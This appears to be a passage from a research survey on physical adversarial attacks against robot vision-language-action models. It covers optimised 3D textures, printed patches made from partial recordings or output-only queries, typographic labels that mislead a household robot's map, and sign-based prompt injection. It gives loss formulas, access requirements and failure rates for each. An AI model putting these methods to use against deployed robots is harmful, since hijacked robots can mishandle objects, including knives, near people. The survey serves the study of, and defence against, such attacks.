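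Tex3D uses composite rendering too. The simulator MuJoCo draws the background, and the differentiable renderer nvdiffrast draws the object. Chen and colleagues had to align the two so that each point of the object falls on the same pixel in both and is lit the same way. Without position alignment, OpenVLA's average failure rate under attack fell from 88.1% to 65.8%, and without the lighting model it fell to 76.8%. Drawing the whole scene with nvdiffrast gave a failure rate of 84.6%, but each optimisation step took about 24.8 seconds, up from 7.2.

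With the object's original colours, OpenVLA failed at most 1.2 percentage points more often on the combined images than on MuJoCo's own. This suggests good alignment, but a renderer can change what a model computes internally without changing how often it fails. In *RefCloth*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) computed a pattern for a tablecloth and found that drawing even a plain cloth with a different renderer changed the attacked model's features by 8.58% to 25.74%.

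Such a difference can mislead the optimisation. Suppose that the software wants to change the features as much as possible, and compares the patterned object in one renderer with the plain object in another. It then measures

|d + b|² = |d|² + 2d·b + |b|²

where d is the change due to the pattern and b is the change due to the renderer. If b is 2 for some feature, a pattern that changes this feature by 1 scores 9, and one that changes it by −1 scores 1, although both have equally large effects. The software would favour patterns that add to the renderer's error, which won't be there when a real camera takes the picture. Liu and colleagues removed b by drawing the plain cloth with the same renderer as the patterned one.

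### Giving the grasp more weight

A task may take a couple of hundred steps, and an error matters more at some of them than at others. If a gripper drifts two centimetres sideways in mid-air, it can correct itself, but if it closes two centimetres to the side of a bowl, it will probably miss. Tex3D therefore gives each moment a weight. For a targeted attack, it minimises

Σ wₜ · (average over views of |π(oₜ, l) − aₜ|)

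where wₜ is the weight at time t, π(oₜ, l) is the movement that the model chooses from the altered image and the instruction, and aₜ is the movement that the attacker wants.

In one example, the weight was 0.20 at the start, 0.37 while the arm reached for the object, 0.90 during the grasp, 0.32 while the arm carried the object and 0.20 while it put the object down. The grasp accounts for 45% of the total. On OpenVLA, the chosen weights produced an average failure rate of 88.1%, compared with 82.1% for equal weights and 73.7% for random ones, so most of the attack's effect doesn't depend on the weighting.

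The software stores a colour at each vertex of the mesh, which also stabilises the optimisation. It varies the viewpoint, distance, brightness, contrast and blur, as expectation over transformation requires.

| Average task failure rate | Original colours | Random noise on the object | Computed texture |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 24.1% | 31.1% | 88.1% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 6.5% | 76.0% |
| π0 | 4.6% | 10.7% | 71.8% |
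| π0.5 | 2.8% | 7.4% | 69.3% |

These results are for the untargeted attack. The random noise had little effect, so the robots did not fail merely because the object looked unfamiliar. Standard filters on the camera image, such as JPEG compression, made almost no difference to the attack.

### Failures, hijacks and ordinary mistakes

The targeted version of Tex3D caused slightly more failures, with failure rates ranging from 71.2% on π0.5 to 90.5% on OpenVLA. But these figures count any failure, so they don't show how often the gripper went where the attacker wanted. The models' movements were, on average, close to the ones the attacker wanted. Lee and colleagues counted the trials that ended at the patterned object, but Chen and colleagues' tables include no equivalent count.

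In *UniTexture*, Dai, Dai and colleagues (2026) computed textures meant to push a simulated robot arm upwards. One for a bowl cut OpenVLA's success rate from 84% to 25%, but the arm's movements shifted slightly downwards on average, so the attack disrupted the robot without controlling it. With π0.5, a plate designed to push the arm up reduced the success rate from 99% to 33%, while one designed to push it down reduced the rate only to 91%, probably because the arm has to go down to the table anyway.

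Raw failure rates also include mistakes that the robot would have made without an attack. *DMT-Attack* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2026) corrects for this by counting only trials that the model completed with a plain reference image. Even so, natural-looking pictures that nobody had optimised had a success rate of 19.7%, because robots do not fail on the same trials every time. On one group of tasks, π0.5 completed 26 of 30 trials with both the plain image and a random picture. Three successes had become failures and three failures had become successes, so the random picture had a "success rate" of 11.5% (3 of 26) without making the robot any worse. The increases of 64.0 to 71.3 percentage points in the Tex3D table are much too large for this to explain.

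Dai and colleagues also point out that Tex3D computes a separate texture for each task, so its attacker must know the robot's instructions in advance. They computed one texture for a plate or bowl and used it in all ten tasks of a group. Across eight combinations of model, object and task group, average success fell from 90.0% to 48.4%. An attacker who knows only that the robot will work near a certain bowl can therefore still cause many failures, but less reliably. On one task group, π0.5 still succeeded in 72% to 77% of trials.

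### Transfer between families of models

Chen and colleagues tried textures on models for which they hadn't computed them. The table shows failure rates averaged over the four task groups.

| Computed on | Tested on | Original colours | Transferred texture | Texture computed for the tested model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7% | 66.7% | 76.0% |
| π0 | π0.5 | 2.8% | 54.8% | 69.3% |
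| π0 | OpenVLA | 24.1% | 52.5% | 88.1% |
| OpenVLA | π0.5 | 2.8% | 32.1% | 69.3% |

The attack lost fairly little strength when a texture computed for one version of OpenVLA was used against another, as with AdvOF and the versions of CLIP. A texture computed for a different model family is much weaker. On π0.5, a texture computed for OpenVLA caused fewer than half as many failures as one computed for π0.5.

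Dai and colleagues found even weaker transfer in this direction. With their OpenVLA textures, π0.5 still succeeded in 92% to 97% of trials, hardly worse than with random noise. Their textures had to work for ten tasks at once and targeted a single direction of movement, which may explain part of the disagreement. In the other direction, their π0.5 textures reduced OpenVLA's success to between 26% and 61%. Some of this apparent transfer may be a general weakness to unfamiliar surfaces, since random noise on a bowl lowered OpenVLA's success from 77% to 53% on one task group.

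### 3D-printed objects and a Panda arm

Chen and colleagues ran the physical test of Tex3D on a Franka Panda, a common research arm, with a single colour camera. They 3D-printed the objects for several pick-and-place tasks, with and without computed textures, and ran 100 trials of each task. With objects at various offsets from their usual positions, the arm failed in 66.8% to 67.6% of trials with the computed textures.

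They compared the textured object with a flat patch made by the method of *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2025). The patch caused 40.8% to 50.8% of trials to fail, or 49.8% to 56.6% when they also optimised it over varied conditions. In simulation, the patch was the stronger attack when everything stayed in place, causing 100% of trials to fail. That rate fell to 67.4% when the camera angle changed and 63.4% when the object turned, while the rate for the textured object stayed between 80.8% and 88.1%.

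The physical test compared textures with patches, so it doesn't show how often the arm would have failed with ordinary printed objects. If it had failed in 15% of trials with ordinary objects, the textures would account for about 52 of the 67 percentage points. The textures' lead of at least ten points over the better patch doesn't depend on that baseline. This test is also firmer evidence than one with 30 trials per object, because it used 100 trials per task.

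Printing the ordinary objects as well meant that the original and altered versions could share the same material, so printed plastic alone couldn't explain the robot's failures. It also meant that the physical objects matched the shape of their 3D models almost exactly. An attacker who wants to replace a bowl in someone's kitchen would first have to find or make a 3D model of that bowl, or accept that the copy will look a little different.

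Chen and colleagues also found in simulation that a colour change of at most 16 levels out of 255 could substantially raise the failure rate. Such a small change would be hard to notice, but a colour 3D printer could easily fail to reproduce it.

### Flat patterns that stay in view

A flat pattern can be much more effective if it is large or in the right place. In simulation, Liu and colleagues laid their 60 by 40 centimetre cloth under the objects. They computed its pattern using OpenVLA-OFT and tested it on π0 and π0.5 in 40 tasks. π0 succeeded in 75.75% of trials with a plain cloth, 56.00% with random patterns of similar strength, and 13.25% with the computed pattern. For π0.5, the rates were 92.75%, 86.42% and 49.00%. The cloth therefore transferred between model families better than the Tex3D textures did, although the tests differ in too many ways for an exact comparison.

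Size is probably one reason, since the cloth fills much of the wrist camera's image as the gripper comes down. When the researchers showed the pattern to only one camera at a time, success dropped more than twice as much with the wrist camera as with the fixed camera. The attacker also doesn't have to touch the objects or know their shapes.

In *One Patch, Many Policies*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) put a square patch with 25-centimetre sides under the object the robot had to pick up. They computed the patch on FastWAM, a model that learns to predict how a scene will change as well as how to move. The same patch, unchanged, lowered π0's success rate from 93.00% to 24.25%, while a random patch lowered it to 76.25%. An earlier patch from *When Robots Obey the Patch* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), designed to transfer to unknown models, lowered it to 49.00% in the same test.

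The patch's position had a large effect. When the researchers moved their patch to the middle of the table, π0 succeeded in 50% of trials, about twice as often as with the patch under the object. In tasks with two objects, they put the patch under the second. Across five models, the robot completed the whole task in only 10 of 300 trials, but it handled the first object correctly in 253 of the 290 failures. An attacker could choose which object the robot fails to handle by moving a sheet of paper. The researchers report that printed patches also disrupted a real robot.

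These results are consistent with Lee and colleagues' comparison, in which a flat patch lost most of its effect when viewed from the side. A wrist camera descending towards an object views the surface under the object from above, the angle at which a flat patch works best. A patterned bottle works better when the attacker can't predict the camera's angle. A sheet is cheaper and works with objects of any shape, but people in the room may well ask what it is for.

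### The simulator as a source of data about the place

The attacks by Lee and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues required a 3D model of the object, a simulator of the task, and the robot's policy or a substitute. Neither group seems to have scanned the room where the real robot worked, and both attacks needed far less data about the environment than the furniture attack on HAMT did. But a simulator also provides details such as the exact camera position, the position of every object and the direction of the light, which an attacker in a real place would have to measure or guess.

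An attacker can apparently do without a picture of the walls, but benefits from knowing where the camera is and how bright the room is. In simulation, varying the background behind Lee and colleagues' bottle hardly changed their results, and the gripper still went to the bottle in 77.91% of trials. Dim light lowered the rate to 67.80%. The alignment tests on Tex3D, in which the software computed the texture with the object slightly misplaced or wrongly lit, give a rough idea of the effect of larger errors. The attack lost 22.3 percentage points when the object was misplaced and 11.3 when it was wrongly lit, but still made most trials fail.

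The real set-ups also resembled the simulated ones in ways that helped the attacks. LIBERO simulates a Panda arm, and Chen and colleagues used a real one, with objects printed from digital models. Lee and colleagues had a larger mismatch, between a free-floating Panda gripper in simulation and a real Fetch robot, but they kept the camera on the wrist and knew what the robot's goal would look like. In simulation, their attack succeeded about equally often for the two goals, but the real gripper went to the patterned object in 40 of 60 trials with the soup can and 31 of 60 with the cube-shaped goal. That difference could be due to chance, but it is a reason not to treat a simulated success rate as a forecast for a particular room.

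The policy itself can contain information about where the robot works. Developers usually train a vision-language-action model further on recordings of the tasks it will perform, and Dai and colleagues attacked a separately trained version of OpenVLA for each group of LIBERO tasks. If a robot's owner does this with recordings from a workshop, anyone who copies the trained model gets one already fitted to that workshop's camera, lighting and objects. An attacker with only the public model would lack this, and none of these experiments measured how much weaker the printed object would then be.

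## Printed patches made from a partial recording of the robot

The researchers who printed objects for robot arms could run the task in a simulator thousands of times. An attacker in a real workshop may have seen the robot work for only a few seconds. *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) therefore assumes an attacker who has a recording of only the first part of a task. Flat patches computed from 30 recorded frames made a simulated robot arm fail in 81% of trials.

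### What the attacker records

In this threat model, the attacker knows the robot's instruction and records the first K frames of a task that lasts T frames. For each frame, the recording contains the camera image, the movement that the robot made and the robot's state, such as the position of its gripper. The attacker then looks for the patch p that maximises

L(s₁ … s_K, ŝ₁ … ŝ_K)

where s is the recorded state, ŝ is the state that would have resulted with the patch in view, and L measures the harm. From frame K + 1 the patch stays in one place until the end of the task. The attacker can't change it again, and can't alter the model, the controller or the robot's commands.

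This attacker sees little of the task but needs images that match the view from the robot's own camera. A bystander's phone would film from a different position. The attacker also uses the model's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output. Wang and colleagues call this gray-box access, but in practice it requires a running copy of the model, which is close to white-box access.

The timing is also unrealistic. Computing a patch from 30 frames took 47 to 53 seconds on an H100, a data-centre graphics processor. If a robot makes five movements a second, 30 frames cover six seconds, and the shortest group of tasks ends within 44 seconds. The simulation can be paused until the patch is ready, but a real robot would finish before anyone could print it. A real attacker would have to use the patch the next time the robot did the same task, and by then might have watched the whole task.

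### Dealing with the unseen part

The software searches for a patch that disturbs two things the robot will probably need throughout the task, without predicting the rest of it.

One is the link between words and objects. A vision-language-action model's attention maps show how strongly it connects each word of the instruction with each region of the image. The software puts the patch where these connections are strongest in the last recorded frame. It then changes the patch's colours to move the focus of attention for each noun, such as "bowl", as far as possible from its original position.

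The other is smooth movement. The software takes the gripper's recorded path, extends it in 100 different directions and picks the direction that would bend the path most sharply. It then rewards patches that turn the robot's movements in that direction, measured by cosine similarity. In the longest tasks, the first movement after the patch appeared usually differed from the normal one by 30° to 60°.

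With 30 frames, removing the movement term lowered the average failure rate from 81.0% to 67.0%, and removing the attention term instead lowered it to 64.2%. Only the movement term needs the gripper's positions, so an attacker with the right images but no position readings could probably still cause many failures.

### Failure against the length observed

The tests ran OpenVLA on the four groups of LIBERO tasks, with 1,000 trials per group. Each cell gives the failure rate, then the share of the task observed, as a fraction of the longest time the simulator allows. Successful robots usually finish sooner, so the real shares are larger.

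| Task group (maximum steps) | 10 frames | 20 frames | 30 frames | 40 frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial (220) | 33.4% (4.5% seen) | 70.4% (9.1%) | 73.8% (13.6%) | 72.4% (18.2%) |
| Object (280) | 83.2% (3.6% seen) | 86.4% (7.1%) | 90.7% (10.7%) | 89.7% (14.3%) |
| Goal (300) | 47.0% (3.3% seen) | 60.2% (6.7%) | 72.8% (10.0%) | 71.7% (13.3%) |
| Long (520) | 71.0% (1.9% seen) | 73.8% (3.8%) | 86.6% (5.8%) | 89.1% (7.7%) |

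With 10 frames instead of 30, the attack's success rate fell by 40 percentage points on the Spatial tasks but only 7.5 on the Object tasks. Wang and colleagues attribute the larger drop to the Spatial tasks' short, tightly constrained movements, which let the robot correct small errors before the end. Going from 30 frames to 40 changed the results so little that the differences could be chance. A longer recording also delays the patch, leaving it less time to work, so the table doesn't show how much a complete recording would help an attacker who could put up the patch before the next run.

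The results on Hume, a model with a different design, were similar. Average failure was about 60% with 10 frames and 84% with 30.

Wang and colleagues also printed a patch 18 centimetres square and fixed it to a rigid stand facing the overhead camera, the angle at which flat patches work best. A real arm running OpenVLA attempted each of two tasks 50 times without the patch and 50 times with it. With the patch, its successes fell from 36 to 6 at putting a bottle in a pot, and from 29 to 4 at moving a toy tiger between bowls.

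The printed patch was compared with no patch at all, but even a plain sheet can lower a robot's success rate. In simulations by Pang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Adversarial Patch Attacks on VLAs via Ancestor VLM Exploitation*, a grey rectangle covering 5% of the image at a random position cut OpenVLA's average success rate from 68.75% to 48.15%. The printed patch lowered success by 60 and 50 percentage points, so its pattern probably caused most of the drop.

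### What the older attack had recorded

Wang and colleagues say that, unlike their own attacker, the one in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) has access to the entire task. The strongest attack in that study, UADA, pushes each movement towards whichever end of its range is further from the correct value. If the range is −1 to 1 and the correct value is 0.3, the patch aims for −1. The best UADA patch made from complete recordings of the Long tasks caused OpenVLA to fail in every trial in all four groups, compared with 23.5% of trials without a patch.

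When Wang and colleagues limited UADA to 30 frames, its average failure rate was 58.9%, 41 percentage points lower than in the 2024 study. The shorter recording can't explain the whole drop, because the attacks also differed in other ways. According to its supplement, the 2024 study ran 2,000 rounds of 50 updates, or 100,000 in all, on a patch covering 5% of the image. The restricted version ran 50 rounds on a patch of 42 by 42 pixels, about 3.5% of OpenVLA's input image. Wang and colleagues report how long it takes to make a patch computed from the whole task (351 to 783 seconds), but not how often it succeeds, so the effect of the restriction alone is unknown.

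The failure rates may not be comparable either. Under UADA with 10 frames, the robot failed in 12.0% of trials on the Long tasks, compared with 46.3% in the 2024 study with no patch. A patch is unlikely to have helped the robot that much, so Wang and colleagues may have started from a more successful set of trials. They don't report failure rates without a patch for the simulated tasks.

The 2024 attacker needed complete recordings of some tasks, but not of the task under attack, so "full recordings" is a slightly misleading description. The same patch worked on three groups of tasks that were not used to compute it. The 2026 attacker sees less of a task, but that task is the one under attack. A visitor to a workshop might find the older requirement easier to meet, because anyone can download recordings of robots working elsewhere.

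The 2024 study tested this with BridgeData V2, a public collection of 60,096 recordings from 24 real environments. Patches computed on these recordings with the best version of UADA also produced a 100% failure rate in the simulator. But when Fu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in *VLA-Hijack*, OpenVLA failed in only 28.4% to 49.4% of trials, depending on the task group, hardly more often than with random noise. They used 500 rounds for their own attack, and if they did the same for UADA, the shorter computation may explain part of the difference. However, their UADA patches computed on simulated recordings produced failure rates of at least 92.2%.

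In the 2024 study's physical test, a UADA patch made a real robot arm fail in about 43% of 100 trials. According to the supplement, the researchers counted only tasks the robot could do without the patch, so few of these failures are likely to be ordinary mistakes.

### An attacker who sees only the robot's output actions

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (Han, Yao and colleagues, 2026) introduced DURA, which makes patches that look like ordinary pictures and doesn't need the robot model's internals. DURA uses a diffusion model, a program that makes pictures by removing noise in small steps. It adds noise to a normal picture and then removes it in about 100 steps. After each step, it changes the picture slightly to make the robot more likely to take an action the attacker has chosen, such as staying still. It also mixes in 20% of the undisturbed picture at every step to keep the result looking natural.

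With full access, gradients show which change to make. With access only to the output, DURA tries K random variations of the picture, reads the movement that the model returns for each and estimates the direction

g = (1/K) Σ (Lₖ − b) · c · εₖ

where εₖ is the random noise in variation k, Lₖ is how far the returned movement is from the one the attacker wants, b is a baseline and c is a scaling factor. Take c = 1, b = 0.6 and two variations of a single value. Noise of +1 gives a loss of 0.8, and noise of −1 gives 0.4. Then g = (0.2 × 1 + (−0.2) × (−1))/2 = 0.2. DURA subtracts a multiple of g, so the value goes down, towards the variation that worked better.

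By default, DURA makes 2,048 queries per update (K), or 204,800 per patch over 100 updates. It scores each variation of the patch on a batch of recorded frames, and the batch size was 16 in the timing tests. If the researchers counted each batch as one query, the model processed about 3.3 million images per patch at that batch size. The failure rate was 49% with 128 queries per update, or 12,800 in total, and 100% with the default number. The 100% figure is probably for one group of tasks, since the average over all four groups was 86.0%.

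An "output-only" attacker therefore has to feed edited images and instructions to the model and read the exact movements it returns, which takes more access than watching the robot. An online service or a locked copy of the robot could allow that. A real robot making five movements a second would need more than 11 hours to make 204,800 of them, even if someone could change the patch between movements.

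Han and colleagues computed each patch on frames from several runs with different scenes, robot positions and instructions, but they don't state how many scenes they used. The table shows average failure rates in the LIBERO simulator.

| | OpenVLA, simulated recordings | OpenVLA, BridgeData V2 recordings | π0-FAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 23.5% | 23.5% | 14.5% |
| Ordinary picture as a patch | 39.5% | 39.5% | 20.8% |
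| DURA, output actions only | 86.0% | 79.3% | 100% |
| DURA, full access | 100% | 100% | 100% |

On OpenVLA, the attack was 14 to 21 percentage points less effective without access to the model's internals, and at most 7 points less effective with recordings from other places. The robot made the attacker's chosen movement in 67.3% of steps with a patch made using only the model's outputs and 82.0% with one made using full access, compared with 25.0% without a patch.

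For the physical trial, Han and colleagues printed a patch and showed it to a Franka arm that was putting a slice of bread in a basket. The arm stopped when the patch came into view, continued when they took it away, and stopped again when they put it back. This is good evidence that the patch caused the stop. But they don't report how many trials they ran, so we can't tell how reliably the patch works. They judged how natural the patches looked with six automatic measures and no human observers.

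Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, attacked π0 and another model, RDT, with a patterned ball six centimetres across. Their method also needs no gradients, but it judges a pattern by whole task runs instead of single movements. It nudges every pixel up or down at random, runs the task, repeats it with the opposite nudges and moves towards the better result. Each pair of model and task took 500 rounds, or at least 1,000 complete runs, and the computation took about a week. On a real two-armed robot, the 3D-printed ball reduced average success over five tasks from 60.2% to 28.4% for π0 and from 43.2% to 17.6% for RDT. They compared it with an empty space, not a plain ball, so some of this drop may come from having an extra object on the table.

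### Place, task and model

Besides data about the place and access to the model, an attacker may need data about the task (the instruction, the objects and the movements). A recording of the robot supplies data about both the place and the task. But with a fixed camera, the first frame already shows most of the place, and later frames mainly add the robot's movements. So when Wang and colleagues lengthened the recording, they mostly gave their attacker more data about the task.

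Fu and colleagues provide the best evidence that an attacker can do without data about the place where the robot works. The model mistakes their patch for the robot's own arm, which looks much the same in any room. In simulation, patches made from BridgeData V2 caused an average failure rate of 63.68% across 12 models. Patches made from the simulator's own recordings caused 61.64% across the 11 models they had not been computed on. Even an ordinary picture of a robot arm raised OpenVLA's failure rate on the Spatial tasks from 16.0% to 66.2%.

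The robot's model made a much larger difference. The BridgeData patch, which the attacker had computed on a version of OpenVLA, caused OpenVLA to fail in at least 99.4% of trials. CronusVLA, which plans from several images at once, failed in only 11.4% to 26.2%.

Data about the exact task makes an attack more effective, but an attack can work without it. Liu and colleagues used recordings of the ten Long tasks to compute the patch that they placed under objects. The patch lowered π0's success rate from 85% to 3% on those tasks, and from an average of 95.7% to 31.3% on the other 30. However, their calculation also used exact camera settings, depth readings and object positions from the simulator.

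Pang and colleagues gave the attacker even less access to the model. Their attacker has no robot model, only the public vision-language model that the robot's builders started from and a public collection of images with instructions. The patches still caused many failures on some robots, especially in tasks that required finding an exact location. They had almost no effect on models whose further training had greatly changed the original features, or on models that calculate a movement by refining it repeatedly.

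| Experiment | Data about the place | Data about the task | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Fixed | Varied: 10 to 40 frames | Fixed: gradients and attention maps |
| *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* | Varied: simulated or real recordings | Varied: same or different tasks | Varied slightly: mostly versions of OpenVLA |
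| Han and colleagues | Varied: simulated or real recordings | Varied together with the place | Varied: full or output only |
| Yang and colleagues | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed: output only |
| Fu and colleagues | Varied: simulated or real recordings | Varied: same or different tasks | Varied: 12 models |
| Liu and colleagues | Fixed | Varied: same or different tasks | Varied: five models |
| Pang and colleagues | Varied: simulated or real recordings | Varied together with the place | Public starting model only, for three robot models |

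The experiments that varied the place also varied the tasks, because BridgeData V2 and LIBERO contain different objects and instructions. A cleaner test would record the same robot doing the same task in two rooms, compute a patch from each recording and try both patches in one of the rooms.

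## Stickers with words on them that persist in a household robot's map

In a typographic attack, the attacker writes a misleading word where the robot's camera will see it. This requires no calculation, unlike almost every pattern described so far. In a May 2026 study, researchers put a label bearing the name of the requested object into simulated homes, and a household robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of 59 tasks. The robot stored its misreading in a map, which it used to decide where to go and what to grasp.

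### Why an image-text model reads labels

OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* introduced the term "typographic attack" in 2021, after researchers found that parts of CLIP respond to a written word much as they respond to the thing it names. One unit responds to pictures of spiders and to the word "spider". Another responds to piggy banks and to dollar signs, and adding dollar signs to a picture of a dog made CLIP label the dog a piggy bank. In an example that The Decoder reproduced, CLIP labelled an apple an iPod when it had a handwritten note saying "iPod" on it.

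The cause is probably CLIP's training, which rewards it for matching pictures with their captions. On the web, captions often repeat words printed in the picture, as with book covers and advertisements. *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (Lin, He and colleagues, 2023) examined nearly two billion pictures from LAION-2B, a public collection used to train open versions of CLIP, and found text in 54.6% of them. About 15% of all caption words also appeared in the picture, or 30% if near matches count. A model can match many of these pairs by reading the text, without recognising any object.

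Lin and colleagues also used software to paint out the words in each picture that appeared in its caption. CLIP's average similarity score between pictures and captions fell from 0.336 to 0.299. When the software painted out areas chosen without regard to the pictures' text, the score was 0.334.

CLIP's features contain some information that distinguishes a thing from its written name. *Unveiling Typographic Deceptions* (2024) reports that CLIP could tell an animal from the word written over it if the possible answers included descriptions such as "an image of the word dog". If the software only checks how well a picture matches "dog", the written word "dog" can be a good match.

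Some models are much easier to fool than others. *SCAM* (Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 1,162 photographs of objects beside handwritten notes with unrelated words on them. Each model had to choose between the object's name and the word on the note. For comparison, the researchers covered the writing digitally.

| Model | Correct with the word covered | Correct with the word visible |
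|---|---|---|
| CLIP (OpenAI's ViT-L-14 version) | 99.1% | 40.1% |
| SigLIP (ViT-B-16 version), a related encoder | 99.2% | 81.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, a chat model from 2025 | 99.3% | 91.1% |
| GPT-4o, a chat model from 2024 | 99.5% | 96.8% |

The average drop across 99 CLIP-type image-text models was 26 percentage points, and larger notes caused larger drops. A robot that uses one of the original CLIP models is therefore an unusually easy target.

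### From the label to the gripper

The May 2026 study used HomeRobot, a set of household tasks and the software to attempt them (Yenamandra, Khanna and colleagues, *HomeRobot*, 2023). The user asks the robot to move an object, such as a cup, from one piece of furniture to another in a home the robot has never seen. HomeRobot normally uses a detector called Detic to name objects. Zhou, Girdhar and colleagues trained Detic partly on ordinary labelled pictures so that it could recognise about 21,000 categories (*Detecting Twenty-thousand Classes using Image-level Supervision*, 2022).

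The researchers reasoned that written words would not fool Detic, so they added CLIP to make the final decision about which object the user wanted. They therefore built the weakness into the robot themselves. Their defence is that newer robots increasingly rely on CLIP or similar models for this job. They also report fooling EmbCLIP, a navigation program that other researchers had built on CLIP. With CLIP added, the household robot works as follows:

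1. Detic draws a box around each object in the camera image, marks the object's pixels and suggests a label.
2. CLIP compares the picture inside each box with the user's words and returns a similarity score.
3. If the highest score passes 0.28, the software replaces Detic's label and marks that object as the requested one. It keeps Detic's outline and the depth readings.
4. The software writes the label into a voxel map, a 3D grid of small cubes, here five centimetres on a side.
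5. The control program reads the map to choose where to drive, and reads it again to choose what to pick up. It does not check the label against a new image.

As with the recoloured chair in AdvOF, only the object's name in the map is wrong.

The researchers chose the threshold of 0.28 from scores in homes without labels. The requested object scored between 0.28 and 0.30 and other objects scored between 0.17 and 0.25, so a threshold above 0.30 would reject the real object and one below 0.25 would admit some wrong ones. A label with the object's name scores in the same range as the object, so the researchers argue that no threshold can reject the label and still admit the object.

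This is a good reason not to rely on a single cut-off. The gap between right and wrong objects is only 0.03, while shared words changed the average score by 0.037 in Lin and colleagues' test. The comparison is rough because the two sets of pictures are very different, but it suggests that a readable word could easily lift an unrelated object over the cut-off.

### A misreading that outlasts the label

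In this made-up example, a user asks for a cup. Someone has leaned a card labeled "cup" behind a jar, and Detic's box around the jar includes the card. The map keeps every label the software writes to it. The last column shows the average score that a different kind of map might use instead.

| What the camera sees | Score for "cup" | Label stored for the jar | Average score so far |
|---|---|---|---|
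| Jar with the card behind it | 0.29 | cup | 0.290 |
| Another room | none | cup | 0.290 |
| Jar, after someone has removed the card | 0.21 | cup | 0.250 |
| Jar from close up | 0.20 | cup | 0.233 |

The robot picks up the jar, although the card is gone and the last two views gave the right answer. If the map had used the average with the same threshold, the jar would have lost its false label in the third row. But averaging works only if the robot looks again before it acts, since the average is still 0.290 in the second row.

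Other household maps already update their entries. *DynaMem* (2024) averages the features from repeated views and removes cubes that new depth readings show to be empty. Removing empty cubes would not help with the jar, because the jar is still there. *Memory Is Not Ground Truth* (2026) describes a real robot that stops driving straight to remembered objects when new images no longer support the memory.

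In all 40 successful attacks, the robot took the wrong object's location from the map. In several tasks, it read the label early, explored elsewhere for some seconds and then returned to the stored location, which shows that it acted on an old reading. However, this robot takes the location of everything it picks up from the map, including the right objects, so the 100% figure is less informative than it looks. The label was also still in view when the robot reached for it. Removing the label after the robot first read it would be a more direct test. The researchers did not try this, but the design of the software suggests that the attack would still work.

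### Fifty-nine tasks in simulated homes

Even without a misleading label, the robot failed at nearly all of HomeRobot's 1,199 test tasks:

| Result without an attack | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Did not find the object | 860 |
| Found the object but did not pick it up | 159 |
| Picked it up but did not reach the destination | 121 |
| Reached the destination but failed to put it down properly | 49 |
| Completed the task | 10 |

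Low success rates are normal for HomeRobot. Yenamandra and colleagues' own programs completed less than 1% of simulated tasks when they used Detic, and 15% or 20% of trials in a real three-room apartment.

The researchers attacked only the 59 tasks in the last two rows, in which the robot had already picked up the right object. With a label in the home, it picked up something else in 7 of the 10 tasks that it had completed without one and 33 of the 49 in which it had failed only at the end. It carried the wrong object to the destination in all 40 cases, and put it down successfully in the 7 that it had previously completed. In the other 19 tasks, it behaved exactly as it had without a label, so random variation between runs is unlikely to explain the result. The researchers compared the label only with no label, not with a blank card or an unrelated word. A blank card would probably have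 had little effect, since objects that didn't match the request scored no more than 0.25.

The researchers call the overall success rate of 67.8% exact because they used all 59 tasks that qualified. It is exact for those tasks but only an estimate for others. Even if the 59 tasks were a random sample, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 78%. Those tasks were also the few that this robot could nearly or fully manage, and the attack may work better or worse in the 860 tasks in which the robot never found the real object.

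In 37 of the 40 successful attacks, the robot picked up the label itself. In the other three, the label was partly hidden behind a knife. CLIP read the word in the background of Detic's box, so the robot took the knife. These three cases, 5% of the 59 tasks, are the most worrying because the robot carried a knife to a place where someone expected something else.

HomeRobot's simulator made it easy to pick up a label, because an object jumps into the gripper if it is visible and the gripper comes within 80 centimetres. The version for real robots looks for a part of the object with free space on both sides for the gripper's fingers. A label lying flat on a table or stuck to a cupboard has no such part, so a real robot would probably fail to grasp it. An attacker in a real home would do better to put the label on a small box, or behind something the robot can lift.

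The homes, labels and robot existed only in the simulator, although the researchers describe their test conditions as physical. The misreading would probably carry over to a real home, because handwritten words in Westerhoff and colleagues' photographs also lowered accuracy, by an average of 26 percentage points. Replacing the handwriting with digital text increased the drop to 36 points, so digital words may exaggerate the effect somewhat.

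### A printer and a good guess

The attacker needs a printer and a short visit to the home, which is much less than any of the attacks with computed patterns required. The attacker doesn't need a 3D scan, a recording, access to the robot's model or any computation.

The household label only has to name an object, which is less than a related attack called CHAI requires. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) explains that CHAI puts instructions on signs for robots whose models can follow them. It uses generative AI to find the most effective wording, then optimises the sign's position, colour and size. The tests included a real robotic vehicle, according to the abstract quoted in Schneier on Security's *Prompt Injection Via Road Signs* (2026).

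Even so, an attacker repeating the household study would need to know roughly where the robot starts and where the real object is. The researchers put each label on an unobstructed flat surface along the robot's expected route, closer to its starting point than the real object was. They placed it at a suitable height for the camera and facing the approaching robot, so that the robot could read the label before it saw the real object.

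The researchers did not compare different positions, so they don't show how much the attack depends on this advantage. They attribute the 19 failures to poor viewing angles, obstructions and boxes that did not show the label clearly, and conclude that CLIP's score never passed 0.28 in those tasks. If so, every label that scored above 0.28 led the robot to pick up the wrong object, and no later step corrected the mistake.

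The attacker must also guess what the user will ask for. In the study, the label always named the requested object exactly. HomeRobot's simulated objects fall into 129 categories, so one label would match fewer than 1% of requests if users asked for every category equally often. Real requests are more predictable, a label saying "cup" could stay on a shelf for weeks, and the attacker could leave several labels. The study did not test similar names, such as a label saying "mug" when the user asks for a cup.

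The furniture a label is on may also matter. HomeRobot's standard planner sends the robot to an object when the map shows it in the same place as the furniture named in the request. If the modified robot kept this rule, it might not go to a label on a shelf when asked to find a cup on a table.

### Fixes for the map and for CLIP

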